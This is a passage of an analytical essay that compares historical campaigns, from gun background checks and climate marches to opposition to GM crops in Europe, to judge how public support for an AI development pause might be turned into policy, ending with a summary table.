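In December 2012 a gunman murdered 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Four months later the Senate voted on whether to require background checks for sales at gun shows and online. Polls found that around 90% of Americans, including most gun owners, supported checks on all buyers. The proposal got 54 of the 60 votes it needed.

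Newspapers and the President kept mentioning this majority, so people already knew it existed. Senators knew it too, but they also knew which voters would remember the vote. Suppose a state has a million voters, of whom 900,000 favour background checks and 100,000 oppose them. If 1% of the supporters and 20% of the opponents choose their senator on this issue alone, a senator who votes for the checks gains 9,000 votes and loses 20,000. The National Rifle Association had spent decades organising people like those 20,000, while many of the groups on the other side were new.

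Majority support for background checks was also weaker than it looked. In a survey by the Pew Research Center and the Washington Post shortly after the vote, only 47% said they were angry or disappointed with the result, while 39% were relieved or happy. Some people who supported background checks evidently disliked the bill or its sponsors. State referendums showed the same weakness. Washington State approved wider checks in 2014 with 59% of the vote, but in 2016 Nevada approved them by less than one percentage point and Maine rejected them.

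After another school shooting, in Florida in 2018, more than a million people joined marches for gun control across the country. In 2022 Congress tightened background checks on buyers under 21, but it still hasn't required background checks for every sale. A researcher would conclude that gun control had failed to mobilise people if she looked at 2013, but that it had succeeded if she looked at 2018.

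The opposition to slowing AI has a great deal of money but, unlike the gun lobby, shows little sign of having millions of voters who would punish a senator for supporting a pause. Its donors can fund advertisements, like those Leading the Future ran against Alex Bores. Advertisements may threaten a senator less than opposition from his own constituents would, particularly if most constituents who see the advertisements already distrust AI companies.

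### The climate marches of 2019

The Swedish teenager Greta Thunberg began her school strike alone outside parliament in August 2018. Organisers counted more than seven million climate protesters around the world over a week in September 2019. In New York, organisers claimed 250,000, but the mayor's office estimated 60,000. About two-thirds of Americans were openly worried about climate change, although they ranked it below many other problems.

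Students could strike with their classmates at an hour when they were already together. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* adds that the movement built on decades of grassroots work and increasingly desperate warnings from scientists. It was therefore much less sudden than the story of one girl with a placard suggests.

The article also credits Extinction Rebellion with getting Parliament to adopt the phrase "climate emergency". The timing supports this, since Parliament approved the motion on 1 May 2019, days after the group had blocked roads and bridges in central London. In June Britain adopted a legal target of net zero emissions by 2050. The protests deserve less credit for that, because in October 2018, before the large strikes began, the government had already asked its advisers to consider such a target.

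The pandemic stopped the marches in 2020. Congress approved large subsidies for clean energy in 2022 but repealed many of them in 2025. Global emissions fell briefly, then rose to new records. Marches seem to have been better at producing targets than emissions cuts, which cost more and take longer.

A large march may also fail to correct people's beliefs about each other. In the spring of 2021, less than two years after the largest climate protests in history, Americans still thought that only a minority supported climate policies. Their guesses might have been even lower without the marches, and the pandemic may have pushed the protests out of their minds. Still, supporters of AI regulation should not assume that one large march would make their majority common knowledge for long.

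### A ban on factory farming

Polls have found that almost half of American adults support a ban on factory farming, although most of them eat its products. In later surveys that explained the policy, support was close to 15%. People who dislike cruelty may have answered the original question as if it were about whether animals suffer, without considering how a ban would reduce the supply of meat.

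In November 2024, voters in Denver decided whether to ban slaughterhouses there. The city had only one, which processed lambs and employed about 160 people. The meat industry far outspent the ban's supporters, and the ban lost with about 36% of the vote. On the same day in Sonoma County, California, a measure against large animal farms got about 15%.

Denver's 36% support was well below the national polls on the original question but above the surveys that explained the question. The city is more liberal than the country, and closing one plant would hardly have affected what its residents could buy, so its result probably overstates national support for a general ban. Sonoma has many farmers, so its result may understate that support. The two votes suggest that most of the apparent majority support disappears when a ban would close particular businesses.

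Milder measures have done much better. Massachusetts voters approved minimum space requirements for farm animals in 2016 with 78% of the vote, and Californians approved similar rules in 2018 with 63%. As in the AI Policy Institute's survey, people preferred rules to prohibition. Unlike the survey, the votes measured support after opponents had had months to argue their case.

Support for an AI pause should survive a real campaign better than support for a ban on factory farming. A pause would let people keep the chatbots they already use, while a ban would change what most people eat. Poll respondents may also feel some pressure to sound kind to animals, whereas researchers who looked briefly for similar pressure in answers about an AI pause found no sign of it in either direction.

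A campaign against a pause could tell voters that they would wait longer for new medicines or that their pension funds would lose money. A state referendum on a pause would test public support far better than another poll, even if the state couldn't enforce the result on companies elsewhere.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

In the mid-1980s most Europeans had barely heard of genetic modification. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to genetically modified (GM) crops rose from 33% to 51% in Britain, from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece. Three events drew newspapers' attention. Britain acknowledged in March 1996 that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, the first GM crops arrived in Europe that year, and scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep named Dolly.

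Mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep made people more suspicious of scientists who interfered with food and animals. Neither involved GM crops, but campaigners against those crops were ready to use that suspicion. An event can therefore change the politics of a technology even if the technology did not cause it. People who expect a pause to follow an AI disaster may be wrong about the trigger, since a scandal about something only loosely related to AI might do as much to bring one about.

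Small groups of campaigners occupied offices in costume, blocked ships and destroyed trial fields, but they never seem to have brought tens of thousands of people onto the streets in those years. Farmers, consumer groups and religious organisations joined environmentalists, and Green parties sat in several governments. Friends of the Earth pressed supermarkets to drop GM ingredients. The British chain Iceland did so in March 1998, and the other major chains had followed by the spring of 1999. Shoppers lost almost nothing, because GM food had few advantages for them over ordinary food.

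Several countries banned genetically modified crops that the European Union had already approved. In June 1999, five governments refused to accept any new approvals, and the EU then approved none for several years. Field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. The industry lost despite its wealth. Monsanto, the leading company, spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign in 1998.

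AI campaigners had few allies in office in 2023. Sanders and Casar have since introduced their bill, but neither belongs to the party that controls the White House, whereas Green ministers could vote on GM crops themselves. AI products also don't reach the public through a handful of cautious firms, as GM foods did through supermarkets. A French minister could keep GM maize out of French fields, but a governor who bans the training of large models can't stop a company from training them in the next state.

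### What separates the cases

The size of a majority does not explain the outcome. Background checks had the largest measured majority of the six but lost in the Senate. A shocking event does not seem to be enough either, since that vote followed Sandy Hook, and few events are more shocking. East Germany was the only case in which fear hid the majority. The Americans who marched for a nuclear freeze and the young people around the world who marched for the climate had already been saying openly for months or years what they wanted.

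The three issues that produced enormous marches soonest also all had supporters who could be reached through places they already went to: a church in Leipzig, churches and town meetings for the nuclear freeze, and schools for the climate strikes. A person in such a place hears about the march from people she knows and can see whether they are going. This fits Chwe's argument about close friends better than it fits a theory in which people respond mainly to polls.

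Lohmann noticed that stronger protest went with less formal organisation in Leipzig and in Italian and West German data. This may be because movements often become more formally organised as enthusiasm fades, rather than because organisers put people off. Still, the pattern suggests that AI campaigners need a familiar meeting place more than a larger central organisation. October's walkout used schools, unions and existing campaign groups in this way.

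Mass protest also doesn't guarantee success. The nuclear freeze and climate movements held large marches without getting most of what they wanted, while opponents of GM crops won without large marches. The difference had much to do with who had to act. GM crops needed approval, which a minority of governments could block, whereas background checks on gun buyers needed a new law, which a minority of senators could block. AI companies mostly don't need permission to train a larger model, so campaigners for a pause are in the same position as supporters of background checks.

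This suggests that campaigners could push for licensing instead. If companies needed a licence for each new model, as the new agency in Sanders's bill might require, delay would favour caution and a determined minority could hold up a release. But campaigners would first have to get the licensing law through the same Senate.

### Cases chosen for their endings

People remember the Leipzig protests of 1989 because the crowds grew and the government fell. They don't study 1988, when many East Germans presumably disliked the government too but there were no mass protests. They are also less likely to describe China's 1989 protests as a success for common knowledge, because the army killed protesters.

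Choosing cases by their outcomes can make an ordinary condition look like a cause. Suppose 100 issues have majority support, ten of them produce a mass movement, and nine of those movements follow a shocking event. Someone who studied only the ten movements would think that such events nearly guarantee a movement. But if 60 of the other 90 issues also had a shocking event, only nine of the 69 issues with one, or 13%, produced a movement.

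Including failures, such as background checks, helps only a little when there are so few cases. If a coin flip decided whether an imaginary factor was present in each of the six cases, the factor would have a 1 in 32 chance of matching the outcomes perfectly, in one direction or the other. With 20 such factors, the chance of at least one perfect match would be 47%. The pattern of familiar meeting places is plausible because it agrees with research on recruitment, but six cases alone could not establish it.

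The nuclear freeze is the best comparison for a public campaign to pause AI, because both demands depend on a rival's cooperation, require inspection and concern a disaster that hasn't happened. But the freeze had a much larger following, and its supporters had lived with the threat of nuclear war for decades. Background checks are the best guide to what Congress might do with a popular proposal, and the votes on animal farming are the best guide to how a ban might fare against a well-funded campaign. GM crops show most clearly how a small movement can beat a rich industry, provided it has allies with the power to refuse. Climate change is the closest match for a harm that most people expect to fall mainly on others or in the future. East Germany is comparable only to the situation of AI company employees, and only loosely, since they risk far less than East German protesters did.

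| Issue | Majority | Salience | Hidden views | Organisation | What made support visible | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany, 1989 | Unmeasured; 84% voted against the former ruling party in 1990 | High | Yes | Church, few formal groups | March of 9 October | Government fell |
| Nuclear freeze, 1982 | About 70% | High | No | Churches, town meetings, doctors | New York march, referendums | No freeze; missile treaty in 1987 |
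| Gun background checks, 2013 | About 90% | Higher among opponents | No | Stronger among opponents | Polls after Sandy Hook | Lost in the Senate |
| Climate, 2019 | About two-thirds in the US | Moderate, rose that year | No | Schools, established campaigns | September strikes | New targets, record emissions |
| Factory farming, 2024 | Almost half; about 15% once explained | Low | No; support probably overstated | Small campaign groups | None | Ban lost in Denver |
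| GM crops, 1999 | 51% to 81% in three countries | Rose quickly | No | Broad coalition, Green ministers | Supermarket withdrawals | No new approvals for several years |
| AI, 2026 | 64% say too fast; 21% to 68% for a ban or pause | Low in 2025, probably rising | Little sign among the public; unknown among employees | Small new groups, borrowed networks | Polls, insiders' warnings, October walkout | Local limits, no national pause |
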